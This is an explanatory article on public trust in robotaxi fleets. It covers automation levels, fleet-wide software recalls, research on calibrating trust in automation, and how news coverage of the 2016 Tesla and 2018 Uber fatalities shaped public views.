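# Public trust in autonomous vehicles and how one crash changes the view of a whole fleet

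## What a robotaxi fleet is and what it means to trust one

A robotaxi is a car for hire with no human driver. Hardware and software do all the driving, within conditions that the operating company sets. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, offers rides in 11 American cities by Gizmodo's count. Tesla and the Chinese company Baidu also run robotaxis.

On 16 November 2026, a fast-moving oncoming car hit a Waymo robotaxi at an intersection in Phoenix, Arizona, and three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Suppose a woman in Dallas, where Waymo also operates, sees the headline that evening and decides not to take the Waymo ride she had planned for the weekend.

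She has assumed, first, that the crash reflects on how the Waymo drove. In this case it probably does not. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, which summarises local news reports, the robotaxi was standing still when the other car struck it. Even if the robotaxi had been at fault, she would also have to assume that the car coming to fetch her in Dallas would have done the same thing. Hardly anyone reasons this way about ordinary taxis, because one driver running a red light in Phoenix is almost no evidence of how another drives in Dallas. The inference is much more reasonable with robotaxis, since the same software drives both cars. Or she may be thinking of "driverless cars" in general, or of machines that make decisions, rather than of Waymo.

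Journalists sometimes ask people directly whether incidents involving a few cars change how they see the whole fleet. About two weeks after Waymo opened in Dallas, CBS News asked regular riders there how they felt. The story covered a Waymo that had stopped in oncoming traffic in Arizona and another that had stopped near train tracks in Austin. One rider, in town on business, said he had never felt unsafe and thought human drivers were more dangerous.

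### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers sort driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale that the standards body SAE International launched in 2014. The division that matters most for trust is between Levels 2 and 3. According to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the public education group PAVE, "you are driving" at Levels 0 to 2, even with your feet off the pedals, and you are not driving at Levels 3 to 5, even if you sit in the driver's seat.

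Level 2 is driver assistance. The car keeps to its lane and holds its distance from the car in front, while a human watches the whole time and stays responsible. A Level 3 car can drive itself in some situations, such as a traffic jam, but the human must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 car needs no human driver, but it works only under set conditions, such as a mapped area and tolerable weather. Robotaxis are Level 4, the highest level anyone has deployed (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). A Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere in all conditions.

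Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a system at Level 3 or above performs the complete driving task, which includes avoiding crashes. So when a Level 2 car hits something, a person at the wheel should have been watching, but an empty Level 4 car has no such person.

Many people confuse driver assistance with full automation. The consumer research firm J.D. Power (2021) showed people seven descriptions and asked which one defined a fully automated self-driving vehicle. Two of the seven were right, and 37% of respondents picked one of those, while 55% picked a description of driver assistance. Understanding has improved since then. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58% correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024.

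The terms for automated driving are confusing. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE avoids the term "self driving" because people use it for systems with different capabilities. In a 2022 survey covered by Autonomous Vehicle International, consumers preferred the same three terms (assisted driving, driver assistance and semi-autonomous) for several different levels. ITS Digest's *Consumer Confidence in Fully Automated Self-Driving Vehicles Continues to Decline* reports that 22% of respondents in another survey gave "Tesla" or "Autopilot", the name of Tesla's driver assistance, as an example of a fully automated car already available to buy or lease.

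Journalists and pollsters often mix the two as well. A Sherwood News story on one poll moves from Waymo's robotaxis to Tesla's, and then to a question about who is to blame for deaths in cars using Full Self-Driving, a feature Tesla sells to private owners. (Nearly 90% said Tesla was at least partly to blame.) The confusion is understandable, since Tesla's robotaxis and the software it sells have similar names, but it makes poll answers hard to interpret. Someone who tells a pollster that she would not be comfortable in a driverless car may be thinking of a crash in a car with a human at the wheel.

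### One fleet, one piece of software

All the cars in a fleet run the same automated driving system, so a software release that adds a fault can add it to every car. The clearest public record of this happening involves school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and stay stopped until the lights go off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes what went wrong.

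Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a Waymo waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes registered itself as being in the way and moved off to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing. The fault came from the combination of the two features, neither of which was a mistake by itself. Waymo reported that all 3,067 cars had the defect, which would be unusual for a mechanical recall, where often only some of the parts in a batch are bad.

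A fault present in every car may cause problems only rarely. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault over about seven weeks.

The repair went out the same way as the fault, but in stages. Waymo installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November, so for about twelve days two cars in the same fleet could behave differently at the same bus. Restrictions on where cars may go can spread faster than new code. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By the end of that day every affected car had tighter weather limits and updated maps, as NHTSA (2026) recorded in its acknowledgement of the recall, while a lasting remedy was still in development. Although one car had encountered the flood, the recall covered 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business'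 *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

None of this automatically applies to another company. Each develops its own system, and riders notice the differences in design. A San Francisco man quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) felt more comfortable in a Waymo, with its array of sensors, than in his own Tesla, which has only cameras. The safety records are separate too. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and they limit the result to the cars they studied. They could not have made the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, which publish few or no mileage figures.

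### Trust, reliance, acceptance and adoption

People use "trust" loosely for at least four things. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, the expectation that the car will drive well, held by someone who could be hurt if it doesn't. Reliance is a behaviour, letting the system drive. Acceptance lies between the two and means being willing to use robotaxis or to have them on one's streets. Adoption is the share of a population that takes up the service and keeps using it over time.

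A person can rely on a robotaxi before trusting it. Another of Axios' readers took one along the highway to Daly City, just south of San Francisco, although she was "ready to have a panic attack", and she became calm only during the ride. Anyone who measured trust by counting rides would have considered her a trusting customer from the moment she got in.

She has company. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, which Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, describes, only four in ten of those who had already ridden said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing it. Among people who had never ridden the figure was 5%. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report a rosier number from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, with nearly 72% of past riders comfortable riding alone against 21% of everyone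 else, but they count "somewhat comfortable" as comfortable and the Pew figure does not. Even on their count, more than a quarter of the people who have taken a ride do not say they would be comfortable alone in the car. (Neither survey can settle how much of the gap between riders and non-riders comes from riding. People who feel at ease with the idea are presumably likelier to try it.)

People ride in robotaxis they don't quite trust partly because they are comparing them with the alternatives. InsideEVs reported that 56% of women living in Waymo's service areas worried more about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver. That is a small majority, and a woman who doubts the software may still prefer it to a stranger at the wheel late at night.

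Trust also depends on the errand. In JD Power's 2026 survey, 54% expressed high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, and 31% to carry children. The difference is reasonable because the stakes differ. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and that past riders wanted this as much as anyone else.

Across a whole population, these measures can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' general impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while the share who would consider using it grew. Stated intentions are another measure. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) found that 56% of respondents said they were unlikely to try a robotaxi if one were available. That result measures acceptance, and it relies on their guesses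 about their own future behavior.

Most people with an opinion of robotaxis formed it without ever riding in one. Pew found that 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, Batur and Pendyala found 7%, and Gallup found about one in ten, according to Gizmodo. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo has operated for years, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service.

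### Mental models and the single driver

People judge a robotaxi fleet using a mental model, a working picture of what the system is, how it behaves and what it will do next. Everybody who shares a road with these cars has one, however sketchy. The respondents who mistook driver assistance for full automation had a wrong one. That mistake can lead to overtrust, since someone who believes that a Level 2 car drives itself may stop watching the road. It can also lead to undertrust, as when someone hears of a Level 2 crash and therefore refuses a robotaxi with a good record. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs, and researchers have studied how to measure that match since the 1980s.

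The woman in Dallas has a more specific view, the single-driver model, which treats all the cars in a fleet as one driver, so that what any car does shows what the rest would do. Waymo encourages this view. Its chief safety officer wrote on the company's blog of "the Waymo Driver", in the singular, which "doesn't get distracted or drunk", and Waymo credits that one driver with the entire fleet's record. This leaves the company in a weak position to object when the public blames the entire fleet for what one car does.

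The model is a roughly accurate description of the software, but it leaves out staged updates and differences between places. If a car has never encountered a flooded road, its driving so far doesn't show how it would handle one, whatever code it runs.

### How far a judgement spreads

Generalisation means applying a judgement about one agent to others of its kind. After a robotaxi crash, people can generalise at three levels of breadth.

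The narrowest generalisation runs from one car to its fleet, and regulators make it routinely. After a media report that one Waymo had passed a stopped school bus, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the company's driving system to find out whether there were other such incidents. NHTSA treated the one car as a reason to investigate the fleet, while the woman in Dallas treats one car as enough to judge it. The consequences can also be fleet-wide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California barred the company from the state's freeways in November 2026, after Waymos had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that Waymo then dropped highway trips nationwide. The recall that followed appears to cover all 4,488 of its cars.

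People can also generalise more widely, from one company's fleet to the fleets of other companies, as the Chinese government seems to have done in 2026. About 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped suddenly on the streets of Wuhan, some with passengers stranded in fast traffic, and the government suspended new robotaxi licences the following month. (This account is from the news outlet Semafor, as relayed in a reader's comment on a newsletter by Gunther.) The suspension affects any company that wants a new licence, although all the cars that stopped were Baidu's.

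The widest generalization is between driverless cars and AI as a whole, and people make it in both directions. Turnbull's (2026) newspaper traffic column, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, opens with the worry that robots will take our jobs or stage a coup before turning to Atlanta's robotaxis. Survey researchers also treat driverless cars as part of AI. Bishop introduces them as one of a growing list of technologies that use AI, and Batur and Pendyala asked respondents about "AI-powered transportation".

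The broader the group being judged, the less its members have in common with the car that crashed. Two Waymos share their code, a Waymo and a Baidu car share a general approach and perhaps some testing habits, and a Waymo and a chatbot share little beyond a family of methods. A crash supports a judgement about a group only if its cause lies in something the whole group shares.

Most polls are too coarse to show whether people distrust one fleet, all robotaxis, or AI. Pew asked about riding in "a driverless car" and named no company, while Marist asked about a service "such as Waymo", which could mean Waymo or the whole industry. If either poll's figure fell in the month after a crash, a researcher couldn't tell which of the three people had turned against. To find out, the researcher would have to ask the same people about several companies, or run an experiment that varies which company's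 car crashed.

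## Research on matching trust to performance, from 1987 to today

A poll can show that people distrust driverless cars, but not whether that distrust is justified. To find out, a researcher has to know both how much someone trusts a machine and how well the machine works. The easiest way to know how well it works is to build it and decide when it fails. Psychologists and engineers have been doing this for more than thirty years, first with simulated factories and later with driving simulators, test tracks and cars on sale.

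### The pasteurisation plant

In 1987 Bonnie Muir argued that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. She drew on research on romantic couples, in which a person trusts a partner first for being predictable, then for being dependable, and finally on faith, which covers situations that have never come up. Her ideal was calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the machine performs, and researchers still use the term.

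The stages have not held up well. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that faith came first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain the reversal by the fact that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it operate. Jieun Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 2021 and found neither order, since dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. Lee and See's explanation may still be right, and it fits robotaxis, because someone who has never ridden in one knows what it is for and has little else to base trust on.

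The best-known experiment, by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992, used a similar plant. Each participant controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run any of them by hand or on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that there were 60 trials over three days, with the first ten for training and pump faults on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. Participants rated their trust out of ten after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

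Lee and Moray turned the ratings into an equation:

$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1 P_t + A_1\phi_2 P_{t-1} + A_2 F_t + A_2\phi_3 F_{t-1} + a_t$$

$T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, $T_{t-1}$ is trust after the previous trial, and $\phi_1$ sets how much trust carries over between them. $P_t$ is how well the plant performed on this trial, and $A_1$ is the weight of that performance. $F_t$ marks a fault, and its weight $A_2$ is negative because faults lower trust. $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ set how strongly the previous trial's performance and faults still count. $a_t$ is variation that the rest of the equation does not explain.

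Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of trust carries over between trials, that normal performance adds 3.2 points and that a fault subtracts 2. This ignores the two terms for the previous trial's performance and faults. Trust then settles at 8 out of 10, because 60% of 8 is 4.8, and adding 3.2 makes 8. One fault lowers it to 6. Over the next three normal trials it climbs to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6. If the fault continues instead, trust keeps falling to 4.8 and then 4.1, and levels off at 3.

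Real operators behaved somewhat like this. Lee and See report that after an acute failure, meaning one that goes away, trust falls and then recovers, with the largest effect immediate and the rest spread over time. After a chronic failure, such as a software bug, they report that trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. The equation has no term for understanding, but performance would reflect some of it, since performance should improve once people know how to work around the fault. A fault in a robotaxi fleet's software is chronic until the company replaces the software, and most of the public has no chance to learn to work around it.

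The equation also gives faults their own weight, so a fault can lower trust even when the plant performs as well as before. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the overall result. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant one.

The equation has an obvious weakness, which is that better and worse performance are mirror images in it. Ten units more raise trust by as much as ten units less lower it, and people don't seem to work that way. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Over 40 trials, wrong advice moved trust more than right advice did. The drop was larger when the participant's final answer was wrong, and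 marginally larger when the participant had picked correctly before hearing the advice. If the same holds for cars, a software error costs more trust when it ends in a crash than when the road happens to be empty. It may also cost more when any competent driver would have avoided it. (Whether people give up on a machine faster than on a person who makes the same error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is a separate question.)

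Later models let trust respond differently to good and bad performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) does this by replacing the single equation with several linear ones and a signal that switches between them. Each person has their own coefficients.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments on a simulated plant and found that operators' use of the automatic controllers depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in doing the job by hand. These two factors, together with each operator's own leanings, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. Lee and See mention a similar result in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

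The plant result most relevant to fleets is that a fault in one controller did not lower trust in other, similar controllers that worked independently of it. This may not carry over to cars, because the operators were running the whole plant and could see that the other controllers still worked. The controllers were also functionally independent, whereas two cars with the same software are not. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 participants search a grid alongside three differently coloured automated searchers. They expected such similar agents to affect each other's ratings, so their model includes a part of trust that belongs to the whole system, but they did not test this assumption. Later experiments have tested system-wide trust directly.

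### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See reviewed these studies in 2004, and most later work on trust in cars starts from their account. They argue that too much trust in automation leads to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

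Trust can match performance, or fail to, in several ways. Suppose a robotaxi completes 990 of every 1,000 trips without getting stuck, and people express their trust as the number of those trips they expect to go smoothly.

**Calibration** is how closely trust corresponds to capability. If a car completes 990 of 1,000 trips smoothly, someone who expects 990 smooth trips is calibrated, someone who expects 999 overtrusts the car, and someone who expects 900 undertrusts it (Lee and See call this distrust). So a fall in trust after a crash need not be a mistake. Someone who lowers their expectation from 999 to 990 after reading about a crash is better calibrated, although perhaps for a poor reason.

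**Resolution** is how far trust changes when capability changes. Say a new software release raises the number of smooth trips per 1,000 from 900 to 990, and one rider's expectation rises from 940 to 950. She expects nearly the same from a car that gets stuck once in ten trips as from one that gets stuck once in a hundred, yet her average over the two releases is 945, which matches the car's true average. Another rider's expectation goes from 850 to 940. It rises by the full 90 trips but is 50 too low both times. A study that measures only average trust would rate the first rider as more accurate, although she has hardly noticed the change.

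**Specificity** describes what a person's trust attaches to. Suppose a car drives smoothly on 998 of 1,000 trips but drops its passenger at the right kerb on only 950. A rider who rates the entire car at 950 because of a bad drop-off has low functional specificity, while a rider who rates driving and drop-offs separately has high functional specificity. Lee and See apply the idea at scales ranging from trust in institutions to trust in one mode of a controller. It can also apply to companies. If one company's figure falls from 990 to 970 while a rival's stays at 980, a person with specific trust lowers only the first rating by 20, while someone who lowers both by 20 is judging driverless cars as a class.

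Lee and See add temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in circumstances and over time. If heavy rain cuts the number of smooth trips to 900, a rider whose trust has high temporal specificity expects 900 in the rain and 990 on a dry day. After a recall, she also adjusts her trust once the repaired software reaches the car.

People may base their trust on what the machine has done so far, how it works, or what its designers intended, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Trust based on several of these is usually sturdier than trust based on one. People who lack direct knowledge can go by category, as when they trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. Lee and See warn that this kind of trust is fragile and may collapse when something abnormal happens, because the category is evidence only of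 normal operation. Someone who trusts robotaxis because "they're tested" is in roughly this position when one crashes.

### The trust people bring with them

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 101 papers on trust in automation and sorted the sources of variation into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, so the same person may trust a robotaxi less in a storm or when tired.

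Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a particular system. Hoff and Bashir split it into initial learned trust, which forms before any use, and dynamic learned trust, which changes during use. Someone who has never ridden in a robotaxi has only the initial kind, based on advertising, news and what friends have told her. A reported crash may be a large part of what she knows about robotaxis, while a regular rider can weigh the same report against her own trips.

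### Drivers before and after a failure

In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) combined Hoff and Bashir's layers with Lee and See's account and tested the result in a driving simulator in Ulm, Germany. In the first of two experiments, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road without an explanation, and then the drive continued.

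The second experiment had 47 participants and added a group who heard beforehand why the car might malfunction (large reflective surfaces could confuse its sensors) and what it would do if that happened. The table shows average trust for the groups that had a malfunction.

| Group in the Kraus et al. experiments | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later | End of automated drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
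| First experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second experiment, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, explanation beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust fell by about half a point in the groups that received no explanation, but it recovered almost at once, and by the end these groups did not differ significantly from people whose car had never failed. Trust hardly changed among people who received an explanation, and the explanation did not significantly lower their trust at the outset either.

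The groups were small, with 11 to 16 people each, and the participants were mostly young. In the second experiment, those who heard the explanation had also experienced a malfunction in a practice drive, while the others had not. They may have stayed calm because they had already seen the car stop safely, rather than because of the explanation. The failure was also mild, and no one in the simulator crashed, so the quick recovery is weak evidence about trust after an injury.

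The first experiment also included takeover requests, the alerts that a Level 3 car is supposed to give when it reaches a limit of its design. Trust still dipped from about 5.5 to 5.3, then recovered. A second request near the end lowered trust again, this time without a recovery, but Kraus et al. took only one more rating before the drive ended, so trust might have recovered later.

The car can also display its uncertainty while it drives. Helldin and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated snowstorm. One group saw a continuously updated estimate of the car's ability to keep driving. Those drivers took control faster when needed, although they had spent less time looking at the road, and they trusted the car less. Helldin and colleagues interpreted the lower trust as better calibration. This is reasonable in snow, but on a clear road the same drop in trust might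 have been a mistake.

### Overtrust in driver assistance

At Level 2, overtrust can be fatal because the car depends on a driver who may have stopped paying attention. Engineers have long known that more reliable automation can make this worse, since drivers watch it less and are then less prepared to step in. The obvious remedy is to make drivers keep watching the system.

Victor and colleagues tested that remedy in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). The drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect system. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Of 76 drivers, 21 still crashed while looking straight at the object.

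Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers had to both watch the road and understand that they needed to act. Some apparently expected the car to respond for them. In Lee and See's terms, this looks like low functional specificity. The drivers had come to trust the system during half an hour of faultless lane keeping, and they extended that trust to a task it did badly. When researchers staged the same event with an automated car that first asked the driver to take over, nobody crashed.

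In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers started responding to hazards later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving and had less time left before a collision. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with people who use Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. One recalled that in the early days "I was just not paying attention" until the system cut out. Another sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel while on a phone call.

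Some of this may not be overtrust. Watching a machine takes attention, and Moray argued in 2003 that someone who rarely checks a reliable one may be checking the right amount, so a single missed failure does not show that they trust it too much. The argument works better for a factory display than for a car at motorway speed, where one missed failure can be fatal. There are also simple ways to help people catch failures. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who took over a monitoring task by hand for ten minutes were substantially better at spotting automation failures afterwards.

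Robotaxis largely remove the problem of overtrust for their passengers. No one expects a passenger to take over the driving, so falling asleep in the back seat adds no risk. Overtrust can still matter when she chooses the ride, if a more careful judgement would have led her to choose another vehicle.

### First contact with cars on sale

Much of this research predates current technology. When Kraus et al. ran their experiments, carmakers could not yet sell a Level 3 car for German roads. That changed with Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which takes over on motorways at up to 60 km/h when the car is following another vehicle outside construction zones.

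Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, sent 30 people with no experience of Level 3 into rush-hour traffic near Darmstadt in a Mercedes with this system. Average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 out of 7, and mistrust, measured separately, fell from 2.55 to 2.03. Everyone said they felt safe during the automated drive, though ten took a while to feel that way. Nine felt unable to turn away from the driving because they thought they had to monitor the car. Scores on a separate scale of perceived safety did not change significantly.

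The participants were inclined towards technology, 21 of the 30 were men, and no comparison group drove the car by hand. A larger problem is that participants used the system too briefly to judge its safety. It was active a little over five times per person, for about three minutes each time, or roughly a quarter of an hour in slow traffic. Trust rose by more than a point, though so little driving could hardly distinguish a safe system from a fairly dangerous one. The result therefore shows that first contact raises trust, but not whether it brings trust closer to the system's actual performance.

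Demonstrations have the same difficulty. In *Drive Right*, Qiao, Sun and colleagues (2022) let 36 people, mostly students, try a simulated Level 4 car in virtual reality, and reported better understanding and more favourable attitudes. But the researchers had programmed the car to drive well. It would be more informative to give half the participants a car that drives badly and see whether their attitudes become less favourable.

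None of these experiments included passengers of a working robotaxi service. These passengers can't take the wheel and don't have to watch the driving, they choose their own trips, and they may take dozens of them. The 2026 rider surveys come closest, but each person answered only once, so the surveys can't show how one rider's trust changes between an uneventful trip and a bad one. A robotaxi company could measure this fairly easily, because it has a record of every trip, including any sudden stops, and could ask riders for a trust rating at the end, as Lee and Moray did after each trial.

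### How researchers measure calibration

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire, usually the twelve-item one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Yang and colleagues, Kraus and colleagues, Schwindt-Drews and colleagues, and Dekarske and colleagues all used it or a shortened form. Questionnaires are inexpensive and can be repeated to track trust over time, but they are hard to use for calibration because trust and performance are measured in different units. If an owner rates their trust in a car at 5.7 out of 7, the car's crash rate per million miles can't show whether that rating is too high. Researchers can test resolution, or whether trust varies with reliability, by giving different groups machines of different reliability, as Yang and colleagues did, but this doesn't show what level of trust is right. Asking people how many failures they expect in a thousand trips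 would help, though many people handle small probabilities badly.

The wording can also influence the answers. Lee and Moray told their participants to consider the plant's predictability and dependability when rating it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this tied the ratings to performance and excluded outside circumstances. If so, the instructions explain some of the close fit between trust and performance in Lee and Moray's experiment, the most famous in the field.

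Researchers can also track people's gaze instead of asking them about trust, on the theory that people watch what they don't trust. Lee found that operators monitored untrusted automation more frequently. But Victor and colleagues' drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, so watching the road is weak evidence of healthy distrust. The direction of gaze is ambiguous too. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people look further ahead when automation steers, and suggests that they may do so because they are less certain where the car is going. An observer could easily mistake this for relaxed confidence.

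The third measure is takeover behaviour, meaning whether and how quickly a driver takes control. It is closest to what matters for safety, and reaction times are easy to record. However, a late takeover can come from high trust, a phone call, or slowness in working out what is happening, and an early one may only mean that the driver enjoys driving. Lee and See insist on separating trust from reliance because time pressure, workload and self-confidence also affect whether people act on their trust. Robotaxi passengers have nothing to take over, so the nearest equivalent is asking the car to stop early or never booking again.

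### Feedback from the car and feedback from reports

In nearly every experiment above, people learned how well the machine worked by using it. After the malfunction in Ulm, the car resumed driving and overtook without trouble, and trust came back. Lee and See describe a loop in which people use what they trust, see how it performs, and adjust their trust accordingly. But people who distrust a system don't use it, so they don't see it improve. This may be one reason trust in Lee and Moray's plant didn't fully recover when the automation became reliable again.

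Most of the public is outside this feedback loop. Some people see robotaxis from the pavement every day and learn from that, but most rely on reports, which overrepresent faults. Someone who takes 50 uneventful rides in the months between two publicised crashes has 50 good performances to weigh against the two faults, while someone who only follows the news hears just about the faults. If Lee and Moray's equation applied to the news follower, her predicted trust would depend almost entirely on the fault terms. It may not apply, since they fitted it to people who got fresh evidence on every trial, and it doesn't specify what happens to trust during a month without any.

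Second-hand information can change behaviour. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings. This delay disappeared when participants heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were, although the participants were working with the alarms themselves.

In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) studied people in a position closer to that of a newspaper reader. They recruited 121 American drivers online, gave them a paragraph of facts about self-driving cars, and analysed the answers of the 105 who passed their screening. One version of the paragraph said that the cars crash more than twice as often per mile as cars with human drivers, while the other said that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. Initial learned trust was about the same for both versions. Each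 group then watched real footage, either of a car that failed to detect an overturned lorry and hit it or of eight moments in which a car responded well. After the footage, the groups differed clearly in situational trust. They differed even more clearly in fear, which averaged 5.6 out of 7 after the crash and 3.6 after the successes.

This experiment isn't enough to conclude that pictures work and statistics don't. The situational trust scale measures trust in the situation at hand, and anyone who has just watched a car drive into a lorry has good reason to give a low rating. The paragraphs were also very general, and Avetisian and colleagues think concrete information about performance might have worked better. They collected the ratings in a single online session of about 17 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the people who saw the crash still felt the same way a week later.

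## The first deaths, 2016 to 2018, and what their coverage did to trust

The people in Avetisian and colleagues' experiment rated their trust within minutes of watching a crash. Researchers can track trust for longer after two real deaths, one in Florida in 2016 and one in Arizona in 2018, because the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, was already polling drivers about self-driving cars and continued for years afterwards. The polls are weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because the news reached the whole country at once and nobody can know what people would have told AAA without it.

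### Williston and Tempe

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, switched on. A lorry turned left across the highway, and the car went under its trailer, killing Brown. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and EHS Today (2017) reports that his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Neither he nor the car braked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation, a Level 2 system. The public heard about the crash only on 30 June, almost eight weeks later, when Tesla disclosed that regulators were looking into it.

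At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own unfinished automated driving system. The system was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Police determined that the operator was watching a television show.

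KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, or some 115 metres away at 43 mph. But the software could not consistently classify her as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. With 1.2 seconds left, or about 23 metres, it classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber had also disabled the car's emergency braking. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors charged her, not Uber, with negligent homicide, as UNC's *Fatal AV Crashes in Media* (2023) notes.

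In both cars, the person who was supposed to be watching was not. Brown's crash is mainly evidence about what drivers do when a car steers itself for half an hour. Herzberg's death also showed that Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, a gap that every Uber test car running it would have had. It was therefore reasonable to treat Uber's test cars as one driver, as Uber itself did when it stopped testing in all four cities where it ran them. But the gap in Uber's software is not evidence that Waymo's software had the same one.

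### How the news described the cars

The NTSB distinguished the two kinds of system even in its report titles. Its Tempe report has "Developmental Automated Driving System" in its title, while its Florida report is titled *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

Journalists described the technology less carefully. On the day the Florida news broke, Fortune's *Regulators Examine a Fatal Crash With Tesla's Autopilot* (2016) called Brown's death the first known while a driver was using Tesla's "autonomous driving technology". Physics Today's *Tesla's Autopilot feature involved in fatal crash for first time* (2016), relaying a Wired story, used the more accurate "semiautonomous". More than a year later, Truckinginfo reported the NTSB's ruling that Brown had relied too much on the automation, but the same article called the crash the first fatal one of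 an autonomous car in the United States.

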